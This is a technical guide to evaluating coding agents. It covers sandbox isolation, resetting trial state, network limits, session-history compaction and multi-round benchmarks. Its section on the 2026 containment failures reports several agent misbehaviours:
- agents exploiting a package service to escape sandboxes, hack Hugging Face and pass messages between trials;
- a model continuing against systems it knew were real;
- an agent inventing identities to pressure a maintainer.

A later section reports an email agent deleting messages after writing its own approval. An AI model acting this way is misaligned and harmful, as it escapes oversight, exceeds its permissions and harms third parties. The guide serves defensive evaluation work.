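Isolation layers differ mainly in how much of the host's kernel the agent's commands can use. The kernel, the core of an operating system, handles every program's requests to open a file, start a process or use the network. The table lists the usual choices from weakest to strongest.

| Isolation layer | How it works | Costs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
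| Restrictions on a process | The host's kernel refuses access to files and networks outside a set policy | Very little delay, but the policy must cover every sensitive path | Claude Code's built-in sandbox |
| Container | The agent has its own files and list of processes but shares the host's kernel | Building an image and starting the container | Inspect's Docker sandbox |
| Container with an intercepting kernel | A second kernel, such as gVisor, handles the agent's requests before they can reach the host's | Container costs, plus slower requests and some incompatible software | Code execution in the claude.ai chat product |
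| Virtual machine | A hypervisor provides virtual hardware, on which the agent has a kernel of its own | Booting an operating system and setting memory aside for it | Claude Cowork; Inspect's Proxmox plugin |

An ordinary container shares the host's kernel, so a flaw in the kernel can expose the host. AISI makes testers responsible for security updates to Docker and the host's operating system. It also warns against relying on an account without administrator rights inside the container, because a capable model may obtain those rights. In a virtual machine, an agent with administrator rights would still have to get past the hypervisor. AISI offers its Proxmox plugin for high-risk evaluations. Its published benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, measures whether agents can break out of containers.

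Small virtual machines reduce start-up overhead. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes a product that runs each coding agent in such a "microVM" with its own kernel. This also suits projects whose tests start containers. According to a University of Cambridge guide, an agent in one of these sandboxes runs Docker commands against a copy of Docker that exists only inside the virtual machine. However, Docker notes that local MCP servers (programs that offer extra tools to an agent) run on the host, outside the virtual machine, and advises users to treat them as trusted software.

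Anthropic compares the costs of its sandboxes without giving figures, so testers who expect to run thousands of trials should measure them. By default, Inspect runs at most two Docker sandboxes per processor, so a machine with 16 processors can work on 32 trials at once. For larger numbers, PyPI's *Inspect Sandboxes* describes a package that runs trials in sandboxes rented from two cloud companies, Modal and Daytona, while Inspect itself runs on the tester's machine.

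Stronger isolation also makes it harder to watch the agent. When companies adopted Claude Cowork, their security software could not monitor activity inside its virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not live monitoring. This is less of a problem for evaluators who run the agent loop outside the sandbox, since every command passes through the loop before reaching the sandbox.

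A container without network access is probably enough for the date bug, because the main danger is an accident. A test that invites the agent to attack something needs a virtual machine.

### The product's sandbox and the evaluator's

By default, Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files but write only in the workspace, and it blocks network connections. Anthropic added it after finding that users approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention as the requests piled up. Requests fell by 84% with the sandbox. This sandbox is part of the agent harness under test. If the tester also runs the whole program in a container, that container is part of the evaluation harness.

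Suppose the agent tries to edit another team's project in the folder next to the invoice code. If Claude Code's sandbox blocks the edit, the model's action was wrong, but the product stopped it. If the edit goes through and changes only a disposable copy in the tester's container, the product has failed to stop it, even though nobody lost any work. A tester who checks only for damage would score these two trials the same.

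Promptfoo's *How to Red Team Coding Agents* recommends defining the intended boundary before the test by writing down which folders the agent may change, which environment variables it may read, and which tools and addresses it may use. The tester can then place a file outside the permitted folders and have a separate program check whether the agent changed it. The guide also recommends checking whether a boundary failure comes from the model, the agent harness, the records or the test itself, because each needs a different fix.

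Turning off the product's sandbox can make an evaluation less realistic, even inside a container that already protects the host. Promptfoo advises using Codex's unrestricted mode only when that is the behaviour under test. Without its usual sandbox, Codex might finish a task by changing files that it could not change in normal use, and the score would then apply to a more permissive product than the one developers have.

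### SandboxAgent in OpenAI's SDK

OpenAI's Agents SDK lets a developer define an agent together with its files. Version 0.14 introduced the SandboxAgent class for agents that need a working file system. The example below adapts one from Promptfoo's *Evaluate OpenAI Agents (Python SDK)* to the date bug and omits the imports and model settings.

```python
agent = SandboxAgent(
    name="Invoice developer",
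    instructions="Inspect the project in the shell before editing.",
    default_manifest=Manifest(
        entries={
            "repo/export.py": File(content=export_code),
            "repo/test_export.py": File(content=export_tests),
        }
    ),
)

result = Runner.run_sync(
    agent,
    "Exported dates are a day early. Fix them.",
    run_config=RunConfig(
        sandbox=SandboxRunConfig(client=UnixLocalSandboxClient()),
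    ),
)
```

The manifest lists the files initially in the agent's workspace, with their contents. The client sets up the workspace and runs the agent's shell commands there. The client is specified in the run's settings, not in the agent's definition, so a tester can change where the commands execute without rewriting the agent.

The example uses the local client, which runs commands on the tester's own computer without a container, even though the agent's class name includes "sandbox". Inspect has a similar local option, labeled "no sandbox" in its documentation. Promptfoo recommends the local client for development and the Docker client for tests that need container isolation. Hosted clients run commands on a cloud provider's machines and suit applications that already work that way.

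Promptfoo's checks for its own example require a span recording the start of the sandbox, at least two shell commands, and at least one command containing "unittest". The local client passes all of these checks. Passing shows that the agent worked in a staged workspace and probably ran the tests, but not that it was isolated from the host.

The agent can read every file in the manifest, and the contents may end up in the trace. Promptfoo advises against including credentials, such as passwords, unless both the sandbox and the rules for removing secrets from traces are suitable.

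### Starting every trial from the same state

A sandbox gives each trial a clean start, which is useful even when the agent is harmless. If two trials of the date bug share a workspace, the second agent may find the bug already fixed, or find a test that the first agent weakened. According to Promptfoo, such leftovers make later results hard to interpret.

Inspect gives each test case its own sandbox, even if the tester defines the sandbox only once for the whole set. It first creates a container from an image, which is a stored copy of an operating system and its software. It then copies in the task's files and finally runs a setup script if the tester has supplied one. Inspect removes the containers at the end, unless the tester asks to keep them for debugging.

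A container image can change while keeping the same name. The name `python:3.12-bookworm` refers to whichever version the publisher released last, so an agent's score could fall from one month to the next because a library in the image changed. A tester can prevent this by specifying the image's digest, a fingerprint of its exact contents. The image then stays the same until the tester updates the digest, but it misses security fixes in the meantime.

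For testers who have to reuse a workspace, Promptfoo suggests going back to a known Git commit and deleting any new files. That would undo the agent's edits to the invoice project, but it would not reverse a migration the agent had run on the test database or stop a server it had started. Creating a new container with the database inside it resets all three.

An agent can also affect later trials if its container can write to a folder on the host. In AISI's example, an agent rewrites the sandbox's configuration file, and the next trial starts with more privileges than the evaluator intended. Inspect blocks writable host folders by default, and the suggested alternatives are copying files into the container or using storage that Docker manages.

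Tests with several user turns need a reset between trials but not between turns. When the developer asks for JSON, the agent has to work on the code it left after fixing the dates. After each user turn, the evaluator can save a snapshot, which is a copy of the sandbox's state, then restore it in a second sandbox and add and run the hidden tests there, so the agent never finds them in its own workspace. The evaluator can also start ten trials of the JSON request from one snapshot to see how much the results vary from the same code. A snapshot of the files does not contain running programs or a session history stored elsewhere, so the evaluator has to save those separately.

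The invoice application may need a password for an email service before it will start. Testers should supply a made-up one. If they use a different password in each trial, they can trace any copy that turns up in a file or message to the trial that leaked it. They can also replace the email service with a mock, a small program that accepts the same requests but only stores the messages. With Docker, the application and the mock can share an internal network with no internet connection. The mock has to behave like the real service, though. If it accepts addresses that the real service would reject, a broken export feature will pass the tests.

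### Package installs and web access

A closed network can make a test less realistic. If the developer asks for a spreadsheet export, the image may lack a library that a sensible agent would use. Without network access, the agent has to write code for the file format itself or give up, and its score will partly reflect the missing library. AISI says that many of its evaluations need outside services because the agents have to read documentation or work with code repositories. It also notes that an agent in a bare environment may infer that it is being tested and behave differently.

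The safest option is to install packages in the image beforehand, but this works only if the tester can predict which ones a good solution needs. An internal package service gives the agent more choice. An allowlist, which permits connections only to certain addresses, can also include documentation sites. Full internet access is the closest to a developer's normal working conditions and the hardest to control.

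Each exception to a network block may allow more than the tester intended. Claude Cowork's allowlist included Anthropic's own API, which the product needs to work. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude upload the user's documents through that API to someone else's account. Anthropic now treats an allowlist entry as permission to do anything the address makes possible, and Cowork's proxy accepts only requests with the session's own credentials. Anthropic says that its hypervisors and gVisor have held up well, and that the failure was in software it had written itself.

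A tester can also open the network without meaning to. If the tester provides no Docker Compose file, which describes the containers a test needs, Inspect generates one that turns the network off. A custom file replaces the generated one completely. Someone who writes a custom file just to set a memory limit will therefore give the agent internet access, unless the file also includes this line:

```yaml
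network_mode: none
```

### The containment failures of 2026

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI reported that agents under test had acted on real systems outside the evaluations. All the tests measured hacking ability, and the evaluators had deliberately reduced the models' usual safeguards. The organisations had made different mistakes about the network.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents exploit software flaws, in an environment it called highly isolated. It used that description in its first disclosure, on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026). The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but agents could install packages through an internal service that downloaded them from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents exploited previously unknown flaws in this service to reach the internet. They then broke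 into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions to the benchmark.

The package service also broke the separation between trials. OpenAI had meant these agents to work independently, but they could all write to the service and used it to leave messages and share discoveries. Some of the runs were therefore not independent measurements of what one agent could do.

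OpenAI had tested this sandbox without finding the flaws, but it did have warnings. In late May, about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. When the package service had an outage in early July, the people leading the response did not know what the messages meant, and the evaluations resumed once the service was running again. OpenAI's monitoring of models' reasoning did not cover these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the version of the monitoring in use by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but the July version might have done worse.

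OpenAI is building stricter sandboxes, and network controls that should still hold if an attacker takes over one service. It requires monitoring for every evaluation that gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It also found that using the agent harness and system prompt from its ChatGPT product could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100.

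OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three incidents in six of those runs. According to its prompts, Claude had no internet access, and Anthropic believed this too. But the machines could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment. Claude treated real systems as part of the exercise and, without having to break out of the sandbox, gained access to systems at three organisations, including a database with several hundred rows of live data. The earliest incident dated from April, and nobody had noticed until the review. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) reported that a misconfiguration at Irregular had also exposed a real website to its models.

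Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed them to both. The second account fits the evidence better. In all four runs with Claude Opus 4.7, the model recognised at some point that its target was real and continued anyway. In another incident, a newer model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. A closed network would have prevented the damage in every case, but it would not have changed how Opus 4.7 behaved.

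Between 25 and 28 July, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, deliberately giving them internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real harm. The virtual machines kept the agents away from AISI's other systems throughout, but there was little to limit what the agents did on the internet.

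Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. These numbers are weak evidence about how the models compare, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort. AISI says it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough as models improved. OpenAI adds that the prompt listed which networks the agents could attack, but did not explain how they were allowed to use the internet. General security monitoring caught the activity on 28 July, and AISI stopped the runs within about an hour. It now requires a justification for internet access and is adding finer network controls and live monitoring.

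None of this shows how often an ordinary coding agent would leave its sandbox. The date bug gives an agent no reason to attack anything, and most coding tests leave the model's safeguards on. But coding tests often have package services, and some contain tasks the agent cannot solve. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed in their messages during the Hugging Face incident were among those 198. AISI found that faulty prompts in some runs had led the agent to believe there was no permitted solution. A coding task with a missing library or a broken test could put an agent in a similar position.

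Configuration mistakes are probably the more common problem in everyday testing. After July, Anthropic searched its recent internal evaluations, including some unrelated to hacking. In those that used its own sandbox software, it found no model that had broken through to outside resources. It did find several misconfigurations that models had exploited, but none led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

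Anthropic now asks outside evaluators who run hacking tests to allow the sandbox only one connection, to the model's API, and to keep the API keys outside it. It also asks them to check the configuration before every evaluation, confirm that each task has a solution, and stop any run that goes beyond its permitted scope. The first two checks would take little work for the date bug. A script inside the container could try to contact an outside website and cancel the trial if it succeeded. The tester could then apply the known fix in the same container and confirm that the hidden tests pass without network access.

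Anthropic also recommends writing network limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than statements like "You do not have internet access". If the network turns out to be open, the instruction still applies, but an agent given the statement may conclude that a real website is part of the test.

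## Session history: what the agent still knows in later turns

When the developer in the invoice example asks for JSON, the agent has already fixed the dates and been told to leave the database migrations alone. How much of this it can use in the second user turn depends on where the information is.

### Where information survives

After the date fix, the session history contains the rule about migrations, and the workspace contains the corrected code. Some projects also have an instruction file, such as AGENTS.md for Codex or CLAUDE.md for Claude Code, which the agent harness adds to the prompt when a session starts.

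| Event | Session history | Workspace | Instruction file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next user turn in the same session | Kept | Kept | Still in the prompt |
| Compaction | Replaced by a summary | Kept | Kept on disk, but the harness may have to add it to the prompt again |
| New session in the same folder | Lost | Kept | Read again |
| Resumed session in a new sandbox | Kept | Back to its starting state | Back to its starting state |

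If the developer opens a new session the next morning, the agent will find the corrected date code but not the rule about migrations, which was only in a message. In the last row, the history records a fix that the files don't contain, so the agent may build the JSON export on code that still has the bug.

An agent can often extend its own code without session history, because it can read the files. A test of session history therefore has to require information from earlier turns that is nowhere in the workspace.

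### Storing and resuming a session

With OpenAI's Agents SDK, developers can pass the earlier messages to each new run by hand or attach a session object. OpenAI's *Sessions* describes SQLiteSession, which stores the history under an ID and loads it for the next run with that ID. By default it keeps the history only in memory, according to a copy of the SDK documentation at Tessl, but developers can name a database file instead. If an evaluation harness starts a new process for every user turn without naming a file, each turn begins with an empty history.

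Codex calls a stored conversation a thread, and a program can start a new thread or resume an old one by its ID. TanStack, which makes open-source libraries for web developers, says that between turns Codex keeps the files it read, the commands it ran and what it found. The Claude Agent SDK also lets a program resume a session by its ID, or fork it, which continues from a copy and leaves the original unchanged. Forking is useful in tests because many trials can start from the same history.

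Resuming a saved session takes time, which can distort speed comparisons. Before version 0.145, Codex loaded the whole session file before continuing. Daniel Vaughan (2026), who blogs about Codex, says one intensive debugging session could produce a file of 15 to 30 MB, and loading a long session could take several seconds on a slow remote machine.

### The airline test

A Promptfoo example tests whether information from one user turn reaches the next. In her first message, an airline customer gives her name and her confirmation number, ABC123. In the second, she asks for seat 14C without repeating the number, and in the third, she asks about the baggage allowance. The test sends the messages one at a time and attaches the same SQLiteSession to each run.

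To change the seat, the agent has to call the `update_seat` tool, which needs the confirmation number. The main check passes if the agent called it with ABC123 as the confirmation number and 14C as the new seat.

The second message doesn't contain the number, so the agent should only be able to get it from the history. This is a better test than asking the agent whether it remembers the number, because it shows the agent can use the number in its work. Promptfoo also checks that the agent looked up the reservation, changed the seat and looked up the baggage rules, in that order.

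"ABC123" is a common placeholder, so a model without any history might make it up. A tester can check for this by sending the second message in an empty session, where a good agent would ask for the number. Using a different random code in each trial would be safer still. The example also has only three short messages, so it tests whether the SDK stores the history but does not test compaction.

### Shared sessions and cached replies

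A tester can spoil this kind of test by letting separate trials share a session. Promptfoo's `persist_threads` setting can keep a Codex thread open between calls. Promptfoo groups these threads by prompt template and configuration and ignores the values that fill the template, so two airline tests with the same template but different customers could end up in one thread. If the second customer never gives a confirmation number, the agent should ask for one, but it might find the first customer's number in the history and change the wrong reservation.

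When trials share a session ID, results depend on the order of the tests. A tester can check for this by running one test alone and again as part of the full set. Giving every trial a new session ID prevents the problem.

Another Promptfoo option, `deep_tracing`, gets more detailed records from Codex but turns off thread persistence. Using it to investigate why an agent forgot something therefore removes the agent's memory of earlier calls.

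Cached replies can leave gaps in the session history. If the evaluation harness sends each message as a separate call and takes the first reply from its cache, the agent never processes the first message in that trial. Its session then contains no confirmation number, and the second message fails. Promptfoo's example puts all three messages in one test case, so a cached result would replace the whole conversation, and ten trials could all contain the same conversation. Promptfoo's command for the example turns the cache off.

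### How compaction works

Even when the SDK stores everything, a long session eventually becomes too large for the model's context window. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe what happens next in *Lost in Context Compaction*, using notation that they also use in a test suite called ConPact. Let H be the session history, ℓ(H) its length in tokens, and L the largest number of tokens the model accepts.

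1. The harness compares the length of the history with a set fraction α of the limit. It starts compaction when ℓ(H) ≥ αL. With a limit of 128,000 tokens and α = 0.8, this happens at 102,400 tokens.
2. A compactor C turns the history into a shorter text, Ĥ = C(H). The compactor is usually a model with a prompt that asks for a summary.
3. The harness replaces H with Ĥ.
4. When the next user message x arrives, the model receives Ĥ ⊕ x, where it would otherwise have received H ⊕ x. Here ⊕ means joining two texts, whereas in the SWE-bench formula it meant applying a patch.

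*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that Codex has a model summarise the whole conversation, while Claude Code first tries methods that use less compute, such as shortening large tool outputs. Codex also warns users that several compactions can make the model less accurate.

In ConPact, the open-weight models summarized histories of about 100,000 tokens in roughly 350 to 860 tokens. Their summaries of 10,000-token histories were about the same length.

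*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,265 sessions from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex in their own work. Compaction occurred in 9.7% of the sessions (18.4% with Codex and 4.5% with Claude Code), and those sessions were compacted 3.7 times on average. The overall rate probably understates the risk of compaction in long projects, because half of the sessions had only one user request.

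Zhu and colleagues inferred compaction from the token counts. They looked for a sudden drop of at least 64,000 tokens near the session's peak, with no quick recovery, so they would have missed compaction of a shorter history. In 86.5% of cases, the drop came partway through a user turn, between the agent's steps.

### Summarising before the next request

After the date fix, the agent's history might include the cause of the bug, the names of the invoice columns, a failed test in another module and the rule about migrations. If the next request is for JSON, the column names will be useful. If the developer wants the agent to store each customer's preferred format, the rule about migrations will matter most. The compactor has to choose what to keep before the next request arrives.

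Tirmazi and colleagues treat summarising a session's history as a communication problem between two people. Alice has the full history and may send Bob one message of limited length. Bob then receives a question and must answer it using only her message. They prove that the shortest summary that lets an agent answer a given set of questions at a given error rate is exactly as long as the shortest message that would let Bob do the same. If the possible questions require a longer summary than the limit allows, no summarising prompt will solve the problem.

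They also tested Anthropic's compaction service with a list of 15,000 items. They told it that they would later ask only whether a particular item was on the list. After compaction, the answers were wrong about as often as random guesses. A Bloom filter, a compact data structure made for such questions, did much better at the same size. Few coding requests depend on every item in a long list, so this test is close to a worst case.

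Each new compaction starts from the previous summary. If that summary lacks the rule about migrations, the next one will too, unless the developer repeats the rule or the agent finds it in a file. The full log is usually still on disk, but agents continue from the summary because summarising the whole log again for every request would be slow and expensive.

### Which instructions disappear

Wang and colleagues study "side constraints", instructions that limit how the agent works and stay in force over later requests, such as "Don't send any emails on my behalf". They wrote 15 of these and added each to the first user message of 50 long histories from each of three datasets, which cover chat, tool use and online research. They then used a judging model to check whether the instruction was still in the compacted history.

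On average, 17% of the instructions survived, but this figure covers very different methods. Without the one that keeps only the last five turns and the one that deletes individual tokens, the average is about 23%. With the same summarising prompt, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% of the instructions in the research histories and 6.7% in the chats. The chat histories are a poor model of a coding session, though, because each one joins about 128 separate conversations, and a summary could reasonably leave out an instruction from the first of them.

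An instruction's position also affected whether it was kept. In the tool-use histories, one compactor kept 36% of instructions from the first user message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the most recent message. Developers often give general rules at the start, where this compactor kept the smallest share of instructions.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied newer models on longer tasks. In ProgramBench, one of its three benchmarks, an agent must rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy it can run but not read. The prompt forbids copying the original, using the internet or submitting work derived from the original. The researchers counted how many of these three rules each summary omitted.

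| Model | Rules missing per summary, out of 3 | Summaries missing all 3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |

The summarising prompt included an explicit request for constraints that should persist. Across the three models, an average of 0.92 rules were missing after the first compaction, 1.93 by the tenth and 2.65 by the thirtieth. Some of this increase may come from the mix of models. The two GPT models lost more rules than Opus 4.6 from the start, and they supply more of the later summaries because they compacted more often.

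Salle and colleagues then turned to SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions between developers and coding agents. They took 44 sessions with compaction, and a model extracted 269 constraints that the users had given beforehand. The next summary dropped 19% of them, but the rate depended heavily on the type:

| Type of constraint | Example | Dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Feature requirement | Add a JSON export | 6.2% |
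| Process instruction | Pause for review between phases | 35.9% |
| Scope exclusion | Don't touch the migrations | 36.8% |

Summaries kept far more constraints in the SWE-chat sample than in ConPact, where no method kept more than 28.6% of constraints taken from real GitHub issues. The two results are hard to compare. Claude Code produced the SWE-chat sessions, while most of the ConPact compactors were smaller open-weight models. The SWE-chat sample also includes many feature requirements, which are central to the task and easier to keep. The SWE-chat judge accepted constraints that the summary only implied, while the ConPact judge required a stated instruction.

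### Checking the judging models

All these figures depend on a model's judgment of whether a summary contains a rule. For ProgramBench, one of the researchers labelled 110 summaries without seeing the model's judgments. The two agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.80 and 0.96 for the three rules, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. In 16 of the 21 disagreements, the model found a rule that the researcher thought was missing, so the true losses may be slightly higher than reported.

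The SWE-chat verdicts have weaker support, because the researchers compared them with a second model's verdicts rather than human labels. The two models agreed on 88.8% of constraints, with a kappa of 0.68. The second model's verdicts gave an overall loss of 24.5%. Feature requirements were lost least often in both sets of verdicts, so that result is fairly reliable. The small difference between 35.9% and 36.8% isn't meaningful, because the second model's verdicts reversed the order of process instructions and scope exclusions.

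For ConPact, a person labelled 50 summaries and agreed with the judging model on all of them. A second judging model agreed on 98.5% of a larger sample.

### Why benchmark scores miss the loss

Compaction had little effect on most of the benchmark scores that Salle and colleagues measured. They varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each scored about the same throughout. Only GPT-5.3-Codex did clearly worse at a low threshold. On PaperBench, where agents reproduce published research, it scored 0.38 at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 at 260,000 and above.

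These benchmarks give the agent one goal at the start and never change it. The agent's work stays on disk, so after compaction it can read its files and continue. The score depends mainly on the finished product, and an agent can produce a good program even when the rule against using the internet is no longer in its context.

Salle and colleagues therefore recalculated the scores on two benchmarks, giving zero to any run that broke a rule. The ordinary scores stayed within 0.07 of the average for each task, however many compactions a run had. The new scores fell from 0.03 below average in runs without compaction to 0.28 below in runs with 32 or more. This doesn't prove that compaction caused the violations, because there were few of them and runs with more compactions are also longer, which gives the agent more chances to break a rule.

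### When compaction does no harm

A missing rule matters only if the agent needs it and can't get it elsewhere. If AGENTS.md also forbids changes to migrations, and the harness adds the file to the prompt again after compaction, the agent still has the rule. The agent can also get the rule from a comment in the migrations folder, if it reads the comment before editing. Compaction is therefore less risky for a team that writes its lasting rules into such files than for one that gives them in conversation.

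Saving the information to disk may not be enough by itself. In one experiment, Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file before each compaction and included the file's location in the summary. Scores did not improve, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on PaperBench fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. An advantage of an instruction file is that the harness loads it even if the agent doesn't look for it.

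An agent often follows a rule that is no longer in its history because the rule matches what it would do anyway. In ConPact, the token-deleting compactor kept only 0.8% of the rules from GitHub issues. The model that received the compacted history still chose the compliant answer 80.2% of the time, compared with 97.6% when Wang and colleagues restated the rule. Guessing between the two possible answers would have given 50%.

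Salle and colleagues also checked whether agents in the SWE-chat sessions later broke the constraints that the summaries had dropped. Half of the dropped constraints never became relevant again. The agents broke 7 of the other 24 (29%), compared with 26 of 137 (19%) for constraints that the summaries had kept. This difference could easily be due to chance. For scope exclusions, the type that includes the migrations rule, the agents broke none of the six that had been dropped and one of the 19 that had been kept. The evidence that summaries omit constraints is therefore much stronger than the evidence that these omissions change what coding agents do.

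### Forgetting or disobeying

If an agent edits a migration after compaction despite a rule against it, it may have lost the rule or ignored it. In many of the ProgramBench runs, the agent clearly ignored the rules. Of the 12 runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule, the first violation came before any compaction in ten.

Wang and colleagues tried to separate the two causes with an agent that managed an email inbox. The user asked it to suggest messages to delete and told it not to act without permission. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted messages in 30 of 100 continuations. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction. When the researchers restated the instruction, the number of continuations with deletions fell to 13. In some of those 13, the agent wrote its own approval and then acted on it.

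The experiment shows that restating the rule helps, but it doesn't show what the agent would have done at the same point with its full history, because the period before compaction is an earlier part of the job. The 100 continuations also came from only 20 compacted histories.

A test of the migrations rule can include that comparison. The developer gives the rule in the first message, and the agent then works through several requests. The tester saves the workspace and the session history, checks that no file contains the rule, and has the harness compact a copy of the history. The final request is to make the application remember each customer's preferred export format. An obvious solution is to add a database column, but there should also be an acceptable one, such as using an existing settings file. The tester runs this request from the saved workspace many times with each of three histories: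 the full one, the compacted one, and the compacted one with the rule restated. The tester then checks each trace to see whether the agent edited a migration.

| Full history | Compacted | Compacted, rule restated | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys | Breaks the rule | Obeys | The summary lost the rule |
| Breaks the rule | Breaks the rule | Breaks the rule | The agent disobeys a rule it has |
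| Breaks the rule | Breaks the rule | Obeys | The agent overlooks the rule in a long history |
| Obeys | Breaks the rule | Breaks the rule | The summary changed something else, such as the apparent goal |
| Obeys | Obeys | Obeys | Compaction did no harm here |

The tester compares rates across trials. Compacting the history several times also helps, because one summary may keep the rule and another may lose it. The full history must fit in the model's context window, which the tester can ensure by setting a low compaction threshold.

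Two more conditions make the results easier to interpret. One is a full history in which the developer never gave the rule. If the agent leaves the migrations alone even then, the request isn't tempting enough to test whether it follows the rule. The other is the full history with the rule restated at the end. Restating a rule after compaction restores it, but also places it next to the request, where the model is more likely to follow it. ConPact's results show how large the effect of this placement can be. The table gives the share of compliant responses for six rules in the tool-use histories.

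| What the model received | Choosing between two answers | Writing its own reply or tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Full history, rule never given | 43.3% | 27.8% |
| Full history with the rule | 66.0% | 73.4% |
| Compacted history | 49.3% | 31.8% |
| Compacted history, rule restated | 97.0% | 99.7% |

When the model wrote its own responses, compaction reduced compliance from 73.4% to 31.8%, almost to the level without any rule. But more than a quarter of the responses broke the rule even with the full history, and restating the rule after compaction nearly eliminated violations. Comparing only the last two rows would therefore overstate the effect of compaction, because about 26 of the 68 percentage points between them are the difference between the full history and the restated rule.

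The remedy depends on the cause. For rules lost in summaries, Wang and colleagues had a small model collect lasting instructions from the user's messages and add the list after each compaction. This kept more than 90% of the rules in all three datasets, although most of the test rules began with "For the rest of this session", which makes them easy to recognise. An instruction file is simpler for rules a team knows in advance. If the agent breaks the rule while it is still in its context, neither method will help much, and the developer would do better to make the migrations folder read-only.

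## Changing requirements: can the agent build on its own code?

An agent that remembers every instruction may still have trouble with the code it wrote earlier. For example, if it fixes a date bug only for CSV files, the bug may return in the JSON export. This section is about whether an agent can keep its own code correct while the user adds, corrects and withdraws requirements.

### Tests that follow the requirements

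EvoCode-Bench, the benchmark by Shen and colleagues, has 26 tasks of 5 to 15 user turns each. The paper calls a user turn and the tests that follow it a round, and there are 227 rounds in total. The agent works in one container and one session from the first round of a task to the last. Each round has one or more labels for how it changes the requirements:

- An extension adds something and leaves existing behaviour alone, such as a JSON export.
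- A correction adjusts existing behaviour, such as how the export rounds amounts.
- A conflict overturns an earlier assumption, such as a switch to London time in every export.

Of the 227 rounds, 110 include a correction or a conflict. *Evaluating Agents Beyond the First Prompt*, a blog post about the benchmark, describes one task in which the agent writes a program that builds software from many parts, called targets. In round 1, the user wants independent targets to keep building when another one fails. In round 5, the user instead requires the program to start no further targets after any failure and mark the remaining ones as "cancelled", unless someone adds the option `--keep-going`.

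The benchmark checks each round with cumulative tests, which cover the new requirement and every earlier one still in force. After round 5, for example, the tests still check that the program reuses stored results correctly, as round 1 required, but new tests for handling failures have replaced the old ones. An agent therefore loses credit if it breaks the storage of results, but doesn't fail for following the new failure-handling requirement. The tests run the finished program and check its behaviour, so agents can organise their code differently and still pass.

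Some benchmarks of software evolution don't test whether an agent can build on its own code. *SWE-EVO* (2025) takes its tasks from software releases and can combine several pull requests in one task. The agent has to make a broad change without breaking existing features, which are checked by an average of 793 pass-to-pass tests per task (the median in SWE-bench is 51). But the agent gets the whole specification at once, so it never has to change its own finished work to meet a new request.

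### MT@4 and SR

A round in EvoCode-Bench passes only if every test passes. If a round fails, the run stops and all later rounds score zero. Shen and colleagues chose this rule because later results would otherwise mix the ability to keep a working program intact with the ability to repair a broken one.

Each agent gets four attempts at every task. Let r(t, a, i) be 1 if attempt a at task t passes round i, and 0 if it fails or never gets there. Let Nₜ be the number of rounds in task t, and |D| the number of tasks. The multi-round score is:

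MT@4 = (1/|D|) Σₜ (1/Nₜ) Σᵢ maxₐ r(t, a, i)

The agent gets credit for a round if any of the four attempts passes it. An attempt ends at its first failure, so the attempt that passes the most rounds determines the agent's total credit.

For the single-round score, SR, the evaluation harness applies the reference solutions for all earlier rounds, and the agent tries the next round once from there. Let s(t, i) be 1 if it passes. Then:

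SR = Σₜ Σᵢ s(t, i) / Σₜ Nₜ

Suppose a task has five rounds, and an agent's four attempts pass one, three, zero and two rounds before failing. The best attempt passes three, so the MT@4 score for this task is 3/5, or 60%. When the agent starts each round from the reference code, it passes rounds 1, 2, 3 and 5, so its SR is 4/5, or 80%. SR is higher because it includes round 5, which none of the four attempts reached.

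MT@4 weights every task equally, while SR weights every round equally, so in SR a 15-round task counts three times as much as a 5-round task.

Shen and colleagues tested 13 models in the same agent harness. The three with the highest MT@4 scores were:

| Model | SR | MT@4 | Tasks completed in at least one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.7% | 54.0% | 11 of 26 |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.4% | 52.4% | 10 of 26 |
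| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 44.0% | 9 of 26 |

Opus 4.6 has the highest SR of all 13 models but ranks third on MT@4. Someone choosing a model for a long project by SR would therefore pick one that did clearly worse over many rounds than the top model on MT@4.

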